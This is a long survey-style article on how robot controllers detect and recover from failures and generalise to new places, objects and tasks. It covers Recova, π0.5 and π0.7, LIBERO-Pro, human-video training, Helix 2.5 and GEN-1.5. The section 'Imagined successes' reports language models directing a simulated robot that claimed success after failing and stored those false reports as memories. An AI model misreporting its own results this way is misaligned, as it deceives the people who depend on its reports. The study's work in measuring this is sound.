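When the hand misses, HomeBody tries another grip or moves the robot to a new position. If that doesn't help, it reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan. The drain script only retries a few times. With a second stage like HomeBody's, it would hand the problem to a planner after one or two failed pressure steps. However, HomeBody demonstrates just two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and the drawer video is sped up by as much as 14 times. The motors in the robot's fingers also overheat during long use.

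### Recova

Recova, the system that Liu and colleagues presented in October 2026, is one of the most complete attempts to connect detection, recovery and learning on real robots. It trains a task controller, which does the job, and a recovery controller, which repairs the scene when something blocks the job. Both start from the vision-language-action model π0.5. The recovery controller receives an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down" instead of the name of the task, so the same repair can serve several tasks.

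Before the real robots start, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) builds a simulated copy of the workstation from recordings. It attempts the task there, works out why attempts fail, and writes and tests repairs. Successful attempts and repairs become the first training data. For the four real tasks the agent developed 25 recovery skills. The robots then run through a loop:

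- Monitor: a vision-language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, checks every 20 seconds whether the task is complete, while the robot holds still.
- Detect: every 10 seconds, while the robot keeps moving, it checks whether to intervene and, if so, names a repair.
- Decide: if the robot has stalled but the scene is undisturbed, a person demonstrates the task. If the scene needs repair and the recovery controller has trained on that repair, it gets one attempt of up to 50 seconds. If the repair is new or the attempt fails, a person demonstrates it.
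- Verify: after a repair, the model compares the scene with the starting images. Objects don't have to be back in their exact positions, as long as the task can go on. The robot then returns to its home pose and starts a new attempt.

The human demonstrations feed a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. A controller trained only on clean demonstrations has no examples of the states its own mistakes lead to, such as a ring caught on the tip of a peg. With DAgger, a person shows the right movements from the states the robot gets into when it runs, and engineers add these corrections to the data and retrain the controller. Recova requests help only after failures it can't fix, and it also adds the robot's own successes and verified repairs to the data. One operator can therefore look after four robots.

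The researchers ran 20 trials per task at each stage. Success rates in per cent were:

| Controller | Pencil box | Stacking rings | Drawing a mahjong tile | Discarding a tile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DAgger | 20 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 23.8 |
| After DAgger | 70 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 77.5 |
| With recovery skills as well | 85 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 87.5 |

Most of the improvement came from retraining the task controller, which then made fewer mistakes or corrected them itself. With recovery skills, eight more of the 80 trials succeeded, a small enough difference that chance may account for part of it. The skills helped most with the rings and the pencil box, where one misplaced object blocks every later step.

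Human takeovers also fell. While the robots collected data on drawing a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no takeovers even if people were still needed in a third of episodes. In a later 14-minute session with four robots, the task controller completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people were in control for 11% of the robots' total time.

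The robot can repair a scene by itself only if the repair is in a registry of instructions that the recovery controller has already trained on. When something unforeseen happens, the monitor can identify the repair, but a person has to carry it out. A person would therefore deal with the first cloth in a drain. After enough demonstrations and another round of training, the robot might handle a later one itself.

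The simulated copy reveals some failures that no programmer listed, which is an advantage over a script. But it contains only the objects of a known task on a known table, with no lost cloths or collapsed pipes. Recova is good evidence that robots can learn to recover from failures that recur, but it provides little evidence of how they would handle a new failure the first time it occurs.

### Imagined successes

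All of these systems depend on the last step, checking whether the new action worked, and language models have been unreliable at it. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 by having them direct a simulated household robot. The models had to put three objects on a shelf, swap two of them, and then report whether they had succeeded.

DeepSeek V3.1 completed the swap in 75.5% of its 306 runs but reported success in all of them, so about 75 reports were false. GPT-4.1 completed the swap in 44.4% of its runs and also often reported success after failing. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 34 of its runs across the two tasks, so it had no failures to misreport. Poor vision can't explain the errors, because the simulator described the scene in text. In some runs, a model refused to start because it had classified the job as already done.

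The robot also stored these reports as memories for later tasks. Memory reduced the number of actions the models needed, but its effect on success was inconclusive. The researchers suspect this was partly because of false reports of success.

Newer models are far better at controlling robots, but they still have trouble working out what went wrong. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. Astra often had trouble confirming that an action had succeeded, identifying which condition was still unmet, and finding the cause of a failure.

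The drain robot can make this judgement from measurements instead of relying on the model. After pulling something out, it can run the jet at 40 bar for ten seconds and measure whether the water level falls by about 3 millimetres, as it should in a clear drain. It should also check that the cloth is in the gripper or a bucket, because the water would drain just as well if the cloth had gone down the pipe.

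### Not knowing what an object allows

Roboticists call the actions that an object permits its affordances. When Shaji and colleagues asked for all the objects to go on the shelf, many of the models tried to shelve the television. The simulated robot couldn't pick it up, so no harm followed, and the models went on to put the right objects away. A robot that can lift a drain grate might have no such protection when it tries to lift something it shouldn't. (Checks on a new plan belong to a later section.)

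Astra, too, struggled to work out unfamiliar mechanisms without demonstrations, and it couldn't reliably recover from irreversible mistakes. It sometimes lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. The equivalent mistake with a drain would be pulling out the cloth and leaving an open hole in the floor.

Some robots show the kind of understanding needed to deal with the cloth. When GEN-1.5, a robot model from the company Generalist, had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, it removed the paper first without being asked. *Understanding Robots* reports that Opus 5, a general-purpose model, could also do the task.

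A model may also choose the right action but be unable to perform it. In *LIVIN* (2026), Astra directed a simulated G1 in copies of 30 lived-in homes. It succeeded in 61.9% of tasks with hinged or sliding objects, such as doors and drawers, but in only 24.4% of tasks that required grasping something and putting it down. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a November 2026 benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis in which nine leading models directed a simulated humanoid. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine. A wet cloth under a grate is unlikely to be easier to handle than dry laundry. In a separate test, seven of the models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

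### Slow reasoning

Planning with a large model takes time. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that in a simulated test by Nvidia, Astra succeeded more often than models built for robots but averaged about 18.6 seconds per decision when it controlled the robot directly. The robot models needed milliseconds. Opus 5 took seven minutes with the covered bowl, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. Recova's checks are quicker, taking around five seconds, but a problem that starts just after one check can still go unnoticed for about 15 seconds.

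Some of this delay comes from the way engineers connect the model to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by the evaluator Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. New control software let Astra set the speed of movements and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from five to ten out of ten, with no change to the model.

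Giving a robot more time can raise its success rate, but mostly in simulation. When researchers allowed Astra ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo, a benchmark of precise two-armed tasks, its success rate roughly tripled because it could detect a failed action and try something else. They couldn't rely on extra steps with real robots because of safety limits, wear on the machine and urgent tasks.

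The drain robot should shut off its jet by a fixed rule before it consults the model. One decision takes 18.6 seconds. If the jet kept running into the blocked drain, the water would rise about 9 millimetres in that time, and a rise of 20 millimetres floods the corridor. With the jet off, the decision only delays the work. The robot should take a new picture before it reaches for the grate, since somebody may have stepped onto it in the meantime.

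## Training controllers that work in new places and on new objects

A planner that takes 18 seconds per decision can choose to lift the grate, but a faster controller has to move the gripper, in a building whose drains may appear in no training data. Vision-language-action models are the most common attempt at such a controller. How well they generalise depends on what is new, and for the drain robot that could be:

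- a place, such as another building with a familiar kind of grate
- an object, such as a grate with an unusual handle
- a task, such as lifting the grate when the robot has only ever washed drains
- a kind of trouble, such as a hidden blockage that makes washing the wrong thing to do.

Researchers call a test zero-shot if the robot had no training data from the test place, object or task, though often only one of the three is new.

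### How the models work

Engineers usually build a vision-language-action model in four steps:

1. They start with a vision-language network that has already trained on images and text from the web. In π0.7, a 2026 model from Physical Intelligence, this part has about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).
2. They attach a smaller network that outputs movements, with 860 million parameters in π0.7.
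3. They train the model on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, mixed with captioned images and questions about pictures.
4. They train it further on the data closest to its intended job.

Google's RT-2, from 2023, controlled a robot with a single network trained on both web data and robot demonstrations. People had steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 of these demonstrations over 17 months. The robot could pick up a drinks can and move it towards a photo of Taylor Swift, even though she appeared nowhere in the demonstrations, because the network had learned about her from the web. But according to Understanding AI, the smallest version moved jerkily because it produced only about five movements a second, and a robot ideally needs about 50.

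Newer models output around 50 movements at once, using a method called flow matching. In training, the program mixes a recorded movement *A* with random noise *ε*:

noisy movement = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

Here *τ* is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the noisy movement, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to output the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, *A* − *ε*. When the robot runs, the program starts from pure noise and takes a few small steps in the direction the network outputs.

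Suppose the only correct movement is 4 centimetres to the right and the random starting value is −2. The direction is 4 − (−2) = 6, so each of five steps adds a fifth of that, or 1.2. The value goes from −2 to −0.8, 0.4, 1.6, 2.8 and 4. A real model does this for every joint and all 50 movements at once.

Flow matching also works when demonstrations differ. If half the people steered the gripper to the left of a tap and half to the right, a network that learned the average would drive it into the tap. A network trained with flow matching steers the gripper to one side or the other, depending on its random starting point.

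π0.5, the 2025 model that several earlier experiments used, runs in a loop. It takes the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a task such as "clean the bedroom", and first outputs the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow". The movement network then turns that step into one second of movements. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, describe a very simple system below this, which follows the movements without any path planning or collision detection. If the network sends the arm towards somebody's hand, no other program checks the path.

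### Cleaning homes that were absent from training

π0.5 trained on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. This was only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots and the web, among other sources.

Black and colleagues tested robots in three real homes that were not in the training data, having them put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer. Most tasks took two to five minutes, and the robots did reasonably well in every home. The researchers scored roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. The homes and the individual objects were new, but the training data contained plenty of similar tidying.

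The researchers then trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the amount of data the same, and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well on these tasks as one trained in the test rooms.

The other data sources were essential to this result. A version trained only on the mobile robots' data from the 104 locations did much worse, as did one trained in the test rooms without the other sources.

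Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) shows what happened when the company left out one source at a time. The robot had to move a named object into a drawer, and the table gives its success rate:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

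The full model did better with new kinds of object than with familiar ones, probably because the new ones happened to be easier to handle. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons across columns. Web data helped only with new kinds of object, presumably because it taught the network what they look like.

Recordings of fixed arms made the largest difference. The arms are light enough to carry from home to home, so the researchers could record them in a wider range of places than they could the mobile robots. A maker of drain robots could likewise take an arm and a camera to many buildings, without the tank, pump and wheels.

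π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes its own arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes it opened and closed the same drawer several times. A stiff grate with dirty water underneath would combine several of these difficulties.

### Adding labels and pictures to the instruction

More data can make a controller worse if much of it shows slow or clumsy work, because the network learns a mixture of good and bad movements. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues dealt with this by labelling the data used to train the model of the same name. Each instruction came with the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a note of whether the robot was making a mistake at that point. The network learned which movements go with which labels. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies quality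 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recordings reached.

The researchers tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained versions of the model on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. As they added worse demonstrations, the model kept improving if it was trained with labels but could get worse without them. Failed attempts at lifting a grate are therefore worth keeping if somebody marks them as failures.

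The prompt can also contain a picture of the goal, which can show details that an instruction like "open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how to grip the handle. A separate image generator uses the current camera view and the next step to produce a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. It makes a new picture when the step changes, or after four seconds.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, they gave the robot three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying, using furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions correctly than π0.5 or π0.6 did.

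The researchers admit that with so much training data it is hard to tell how new any instruction was, so they also gave the robot instructions that contradicted its training. One task was to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, when robots in the data always did the reverse. Another was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than the older models at both, although it needed the generated pictures for the microwave task.

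It could also transfer a skill to a different robot. The company had collected no laundry data on a large two-armed robot, but the robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate. Ten experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with that robot either, achieved 80.6% by remote control.

### Teaching a new appliance by talking

π0.7 could do some short new tasks immediately, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. But when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which can take five minutes and has several stages, it failed. A person then coached it through the stages aloud: grasp the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. The robot could follow these instructions because each was close to something it had already learned.

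The researchers used the recorded coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, so nobody had to steer the arm to teach the robot the new task. That part learned to issue the same kinds of instruction by itself. On five tasks, including toasting a bagel, the robot then performed roughly as well without a person as it had with live coaching.

Appliances similar to the air fryer appeared in videos of people and in data from other groups, so it was not completely new to the model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports only "the first signs" that the model can recombine skills to solve new problems.

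The robot's success depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. In an early experiment described in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, the robot succeeded with the air fryer only 5% of the time. After a researcher named Shi spent about half an hour improving the explanation, it succeeded 95% of the time. A cleaner coaching a drain robot would probably also need some practice, or a list of phrases known to work.

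### Which extra data helps

Most of the evidence on π0.5 and π0.7 comes from the company that sells access to its models. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a Toyota Research Institute study presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, is a useful check. Co-training means training on the robot's own demonstrations together with other kinds of data. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 controllers and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real runs.

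The basic version trained on 523 hours of demonstrations covering 403 tasks. The researchers added one kind of data at a time:

| Added data | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Images with questions and answers | Clear improvement |
| Written descriptions of the robot's movements | Clear improvement |
| Demonstrations from other kinds of robot | Clear improvement |
| Videos of people, with written descriptions | Clear improvement |
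| Videos of people, converted into movement codes | Helped only when robot data was scarce |
| The robot's own movements, converted into codes | No reliable benefit, and one type of code did harm |

The useful kinds of data also helped robots follow instructions and cope with changes in lighting, colour and camera position. None of the six kinds had a significant effect on familiar tasks under normal conditions, so an engineer who tested only in that setting would miss the benefits of the extra data.

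Black and colleagues also used FAST, the type of code that did harm, in π0.5's first training phase because it makes training faster. Lin and colleagues found that FAST worked better when they included other robots' data, and they suggest that it might help if there were far more robot data than they had. The two results may differ because of scale, but neither paper tests that directly.

A controller trained on all the helpful kinds of data succeeded in 72.6% of runs on new tasks in simulation. These tasks required new skills, such as picking out the red food or putting several objects down in order, but the objects and surroundings were familiar. For each of three longer real-world tasks, such as packing items into a string bag, the researchers gave the controller 200 more demonstrations. It then completed 90.2% of the work on average.

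### Robots that repeat memorised movements

The most common benchmark for these models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time, but they are tested on the tasks they were trained on, with the objects in almost the same positions.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the tests to find out what the models had learned. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still fetched the salad dressing.

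Models also failed to combine tasks. A robot could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

When the objects' positions were swapped or the task was changed, π0 averaged 0% success and π0.5 averaged 12.8% across the two kinds of change, according to the table of published results that Liu and colleagues compiled for Recova. π0.5 succeeded in 17% to 38% of runs with swapped positions, but in at most 1% with a changed task.

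Average scores are much higher when tests cover more kinds of change. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports that π0 averages 36% when a test also includes reworded instructions, different-looking objects and new backgrounds. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 averages 53.3% over four kinds of change. It scores 0.75% on a new task in a familiar scene and 20.8% on swapped positions, so its average on the other two, reworded instructions and restyled objects, must be (4 × 53.3 − 0.75 − 20.8) / 2, or about 96%.

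π0.5 did well when the movements it had learned in training still worked, and badly when it had to move differently. Its high score on reworded instructions is weak evidence that it understands language, because a controller that ignores its instructions would also pass that test.

### How both sets of results can be true

The π0.5 models that cleaned new homes and those that failed LIBERO-Pro had different final training. The LIBERO version trained on demonstrations of LIBERO's own tasks, where each object is in nearly the same place every time, so the robot can succeed by following a fixed path. Across 100 homes, the position of the sink varies, so the network has to use the camera image to find it.

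Similarly, Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on that data will often ignore its instructions. π0.7's results with rubbish and dishes suggest that varied data and detailed prompts can largely overcome this.

The tests also changed different things:

| Test | What was new | What was familiar |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 in three homes | Place and individual objects | Kinds of task |
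| π0.7 in six rooms | Place and many instructions | Most of the skills involved |
| π0.7 with an air fryer | Place and task | Similar appliances in other data |
| New tasks in the Toyota study | Task | Objects and surroundings |
| LIBERO-Pro, swapped positions | Positions of objects | Place, objects and task |
| LIBERO-Pro, changed task | Task | Place and objects |

Scoring also explains part of the difference. A robot that moves three of four dishes scores about 75% in the home tests, but an unfinished task counts as a failure in LIBERO.

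None of the tests in the table measured how well a robot handles a new kind of problem. Physical Intelligence published videos in which a robot controlled by π0.5 keeps working while people interfere with it, but gave no success rate for them.

The LIBERO-Pro result matters to anyone who adapts a general model to a single job. Since October 2026, companies have been able to do this by uploading their own demonstrations to a Physical Intelligence service and training one of the company's latest models on them (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). If all the demonstrations come from one plant room, the adapted model could resemble the LIBERO version of π0.5 more than the version that cleaned new homes.

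### Newer models

Scores on LIBERO-Pro have risen since the first tests. *Beyond Which* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model that reaches 62.2%, compared with 98.9% on the original LIBERO. The 62.2% seems to be an average that includes the easier changes, since the paper's base model scores 53.3%, the same as π0.5 in the wider test.

In the Recova table, MolmoAct2, a newer vision-language-action model, scores 33.5% when only swapped positions and changed tasks are counted. ASPIRE, which uses a language model to write and improve the robot's programs, scores 71.7%, and Recova scores 78.8%. So the largest gains on these hard changes have come from systems that add a reasoning model to the controller or replace the controller with one.

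Tang and colleagues went further by having a reasoning model move the arm directly. They took Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, and trained it by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. In each round, the model receives images, reasons in text and outputs the gripper's next position. It attempts the same task several times, and each attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely.

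If every attempt in a group fails, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing. This happened often with LIBERO's long tasks, where the untrained model succeeded only 0.4% of the time. The researchers trained it on shorter tasks first, and its success on the long ones rose to 39% before it had practised any of them, which was enough for it to start learning from them too.

The trained model is worse than π0.5 on the original LIBERO but much better when the task or the positions change:

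| Test | π0.5 | Trained reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

After more training on two further simulated tasks, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled before. The untrained model failed all 30. The real trials repeated the two simulated tasks, so they didn't test whether the model could handle new ones.

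The model's drawback is that it is slow, reasoning for about 4.3 seconds before each move even on a fast data-centre chip. Its successful real trials took 7 to 24 rounds, so each would have needed about 30 to 100 seconds of reasoning. With less reasoning it needs only 1.1 seconds per move, but its success rate on LIBERO falls from 74.4% to 21.9%.

Figure AI's 56% success rate in new homes also depended on earlier training with recordings of human behaviour. A comparable model without that training managed only 9%, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. (A later section covers learning from videos of people.)

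### What such training covers at the drain

The grate is probably the part this kind of training covers best. A controller trained on data from about 100 buildings could plausibly find and grip an ordinary grate in an unfamiliar building. It might still fail on an unusual handle, and more visual training will not help it lift a grate that is screwed down.

Web images and household demonstrations contain plenty of cloths, so a model like π0.5 could probably recognise one lying on the floor and put it in a bucket. A grey, wet corner of cloth in foam is much harder to recognise, and the gripper may hide it as the robot reaches for it.

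Pulling the cloth out is less certain to work. Picking up laundry takes little force, but the robot has to pull harder on a cloth stuck in a pipe, without tearing it. π0.5 and π0.7 work from camera images and joint positions, without force readings. Demonstrations of pulling stuck cloths out of pipes, recorded with force readings, would help more than demonstrations of tidying another hundred kitchens.

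The training doesn't teach the robot to recognise when washing has become the wrong task. If every demonstration at a drain shows the robot washing it, the robot may well start washing even when it receives a planner's instruction to lift the grate. To prevent this, engineers should record several tasks at the same drain, such as washing it, lifting the grate, taking out an object and leaving the drain alone. Recording five demonstrations of each of these four tasks in each of 100 buildings would produce 2,000 demonstrations and, at two minutes each, take about 67 hours. That is a sixth of the time that π0.5's mobile robots spent in homes.

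Training on such data encourages the robot to follow instructions, but a planner or a person still has to give the right one. In the drain robot, the water check stops the jet and the planner tells the robot to lift the grate. If the planner can't work out an instruction, a cleaner could talk the robot through removing the first cloth, provided the robot can already grip a wet cloth and pull.

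## Learning a new fix by watching people

A cleaner can talk a robot through a fix, as people did with π0.7 and the air fryer, only if the robot can already make each movement. Otherwise, somebody has to show the robot how. Demonstrating by remote control requires a robot for every recording, so many developers now record people doing the work with their own hands.

### What a video contains and leaves out

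*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) surveys ways to train robots on video from cameras that people wear. Such video shows the hands at close range, the order of the steps and how the objects change. If a caretaker films herself clearing a cloth from a drain, a robot could learn that the grate comes off first, that the cloth goes in a bucket, and roughly how her hands moved.

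The video doesn't contain commands for a robot's motors or show forces. *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a thin plastic cup, which a person grips just firmly enough not to drop. A tighter grip would look almost the same on video. At the drain, a gentle pull on the cloth and a hard one could look the same until the cloth tears.

A human hand can also grasp things in ways a gripper can't. In tests with several robots, *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that robots can't always use the places people mark as graspable. A gripper with two parallel jaws opens only so far and can approach from fewer directions. The caretaker may hook two fingers through the slots of the grate, while the robot has to find a handle or a rim.

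Walking transfers from people to robots more easily than handling objects does. In 2025, Figure's *Project Go-Big* reported that a humanoid had learned to walk to a named place, such as the fridge, from human video alone. The network only had to output how fast to move and turn, which means much the same for a person and a humanoid, whereas human fingers and a gripper's jaws have much less in common.

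### From a hand to a gripper

One way to use a video is to convert it into a recording the robot could have made itself:

1. A program estimates where the joints of the hand are in each frame.
2. It works out how the camera moved and corrects for that. Otherwise, when the person turns their head, the hand seems to move.
3. It estimates the path of the object and where the hand touches it.
4. It converts the hand's path into positions for the robot arm, trying to keep the same alignment and contact with the object. The gap between thumb and finger might become the opening of the gripper.
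5. The controller trains on the result.

Errors in the first three steps carry over into the robot's movements. Distance is especially hard to judge with one camera, because a small hand nearby looks the same as a larger one further away. A hand 8 centimetres wide at a distance of 40 centimetres looks as wide as a 9-centimetre hand at 45 centimetres. A program that confuses the two misjudges the distance by 5 centimetres, enough for the gripper to miss the handle of a grate. The program also has to estimate where the fingers are once they disappear under the grate.

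People can avoid much of this by working with a handheld gripper that resembles the robot's. The recording then shows how a real gripper moved and how wide it opened, and the caretaker finds out immediately if the jaws don't fit under the rim. But *TacClip* (2026) notes that portable recording tools such as UMI, a handheld gripper with a camera, mainly capture images and movement. Recording the pull on the cloth also requires a force sensor.

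*OSMO* (Yin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) recorded human demonstrations with a glove whose 12 sensors measure both pressure and sideways force. A person wore it while wiping a surface, and a robot hand then wore the same kind of glove to do the same job. The controller trained on 140 human demonstrations, about two hours in all, without any robot data. It succeeded 72% of the time, more often than controllers that used only cameras. However, this result covers a single task, and the robot had a hand shaped like a person's, whereas a drain robot with two jaws couldn't wear the glove.

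Most developers still add some robot data. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) combined 1,000 human demonstrations with 150 robot demonstrations for each of five tasks. The people wore sensors and provided variety by working with different objects and backgrounds. The robot's scene stayed the same, but its demonstrations supplied commands that it could carry out.

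### Training on people first

Developers can also pretrain a network on a large collection of human recordings and then add a little data for the job. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) suggests that the benefit of human recordings can depend on what the robot can already do. Human video helped only after the model had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. Adding the video then nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. In one of these, the robot data covered putting eggs in cartons, but only the human data showed which colour of egg went in which carton.

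Similarly, a robot that can already grip and pull could learn from the caretaker's video what to pull and when, but one without those skills would probably learn much less.

Figure AI, whose robots worked in 30 unfamiliar homes, relies more heavily on human recordings. It pays people to film their chores and jobs through an app, and calls the collection Index. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people had uploaded over 16 million videos by the public launch in August 2026. Every 1,000 hours of video contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. Figure's software and staff remove poor, fraudulent and repetitive recordings, rebalance the rest and add written descriptions.

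### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

In September 2026, Figure released Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robots that it pretrained only on Index. The company trained three controllers from it, for tidying up toys, folding towels and making beds.

The robots had learned these three chores elsewhere, from data that Figure collected for each one. The homes were new to them, and so were the toys, towels and bedding, which an AI model and then human reviewers had checked against the chore data. Each controller stayed the same in all 30 homes.

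Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) sets out the rules for success. Besides finishing the whole chore without a safety intervention, the robot had to keep to a time limit. The scoring was blind. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied these counts from Figure's own chart:

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | With Index | Without pretraining |
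|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Towels | All four folded, with corners within an inch, and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Bed | Pillows and duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
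| All | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the version without pretraining, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

The rules are strict, especially for the toys, because an attempt succeeds only if the robot handles every object correctly. If its chances with each toy were independent, the robot would have to put away each one about 94% of the time to complete 40% of attempts with 14 toys. By the same calculation, completing 62% of attempts with four towels would take a success rate of about 89% per towel. So the robot may have handled single objects most reliably in the toy chore, even though that chore had the lowest score.

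爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) quotes Figure's managers as saying that there was at least one success in every home. This is less impressive than it sounds, because there were an average of 14 attempts per home.

Pretraining had a large effect, and Figure kept the chore data, network design and scoring the same in both versions. But the weaker version had no pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether human recordings work better than the web images and robot demonstrations used to train π0.5.

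Figure also reports that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index, but that can still be a lot of video. People were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's uploads is about 820 hours. That is twice the household data from π0.5's mobile robots, although Figure's filters discard some of the uploaded video.

In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest. The error in predicting the robot's next movements fell so regularly that the company could forecast the largest run's result from the smaller ones. This suggests that more recordings will keep helping, but Figure measured predicted movements rather than finished chores.

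The robots also corrected some of their own mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot fails to grasp the last object on the floor and tries again from another angle. In other cases it stepped back, changed its stance or walked round the bed to fix a fold. Figure considers this self-correction one of the most important effects of pretraining on Index, but the reports don't give a rate for it.

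All these trials took place in new surroundings, but the assigned chore was always the right thing to do. They don't show what Helix 2.5 would do if, say, somebody was asleep in the bed. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

### One demonstration of a few seconds

Helix 2.5 needed a separate round of training for each chore. GEN-1.5, which Generalist released in August 2026, can attempt a short task after one demonstration, without further training.

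Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 model takes 30 seconds of images, sensor readings and movements as input. An operator fills 3 to 12 seconds of this with a recorded demonstration, and the rest holds what the robot is currently sensing. The model then tries to do the same task in its current scene. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% over ten tasks, including opening jars and handling zips. The company had not explicitly trained the model to learn this way.

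Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations of six seconds each) raised the average further, to 83%.

Operators can also combine demonstrations. Given one recording of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row and worked out the movements in between.

The demonstrations are recordings of people using a pair of handheld grippers, or recordings from the robot itself. Unlike ordinary video, they show movements that suit a gripper. The company says the robot can "in some cases" copy what a person does with bare hands after watching through its own cameras, but it gives no success rate for this.

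### Behaviour that nobody demonstrated

GEN-1.5 sometimes solved problems that were absent from its demonstrations. Engineers had given it only one training step, on five minutes of recordings that showed a block going into an open bowl. When paper covered the bowl, the robot sometimes removed the paper and put the block in, and sometimes it then put the paper back.

When a toy brick got stuck on one gripper, the robot pulled it off with the other. After training on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush. Given a dustpan, it changed its method and lifted the block into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes in the pretraining data and found little that resembled this use of a dustpan.

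These are the kinds of action the drain robot needs, especially removing whatever is in the way. However, the evidence for them is much weaker than for the success rates:

| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 finishing chores in new homes | Measured: 56% of 420 attempts |
| GEN-1.5 after one demonstration | Measured: 59% average over ten tasks |
| GEN-1.5 after ten training steps | Measured: 83% average |
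| Removing the paper, freeing the brick, sweeping with a banana | Selected clips, no success rate |
| Helix 2.5 stepping back to correct a mistake | Videos and the company's description, no success rate |

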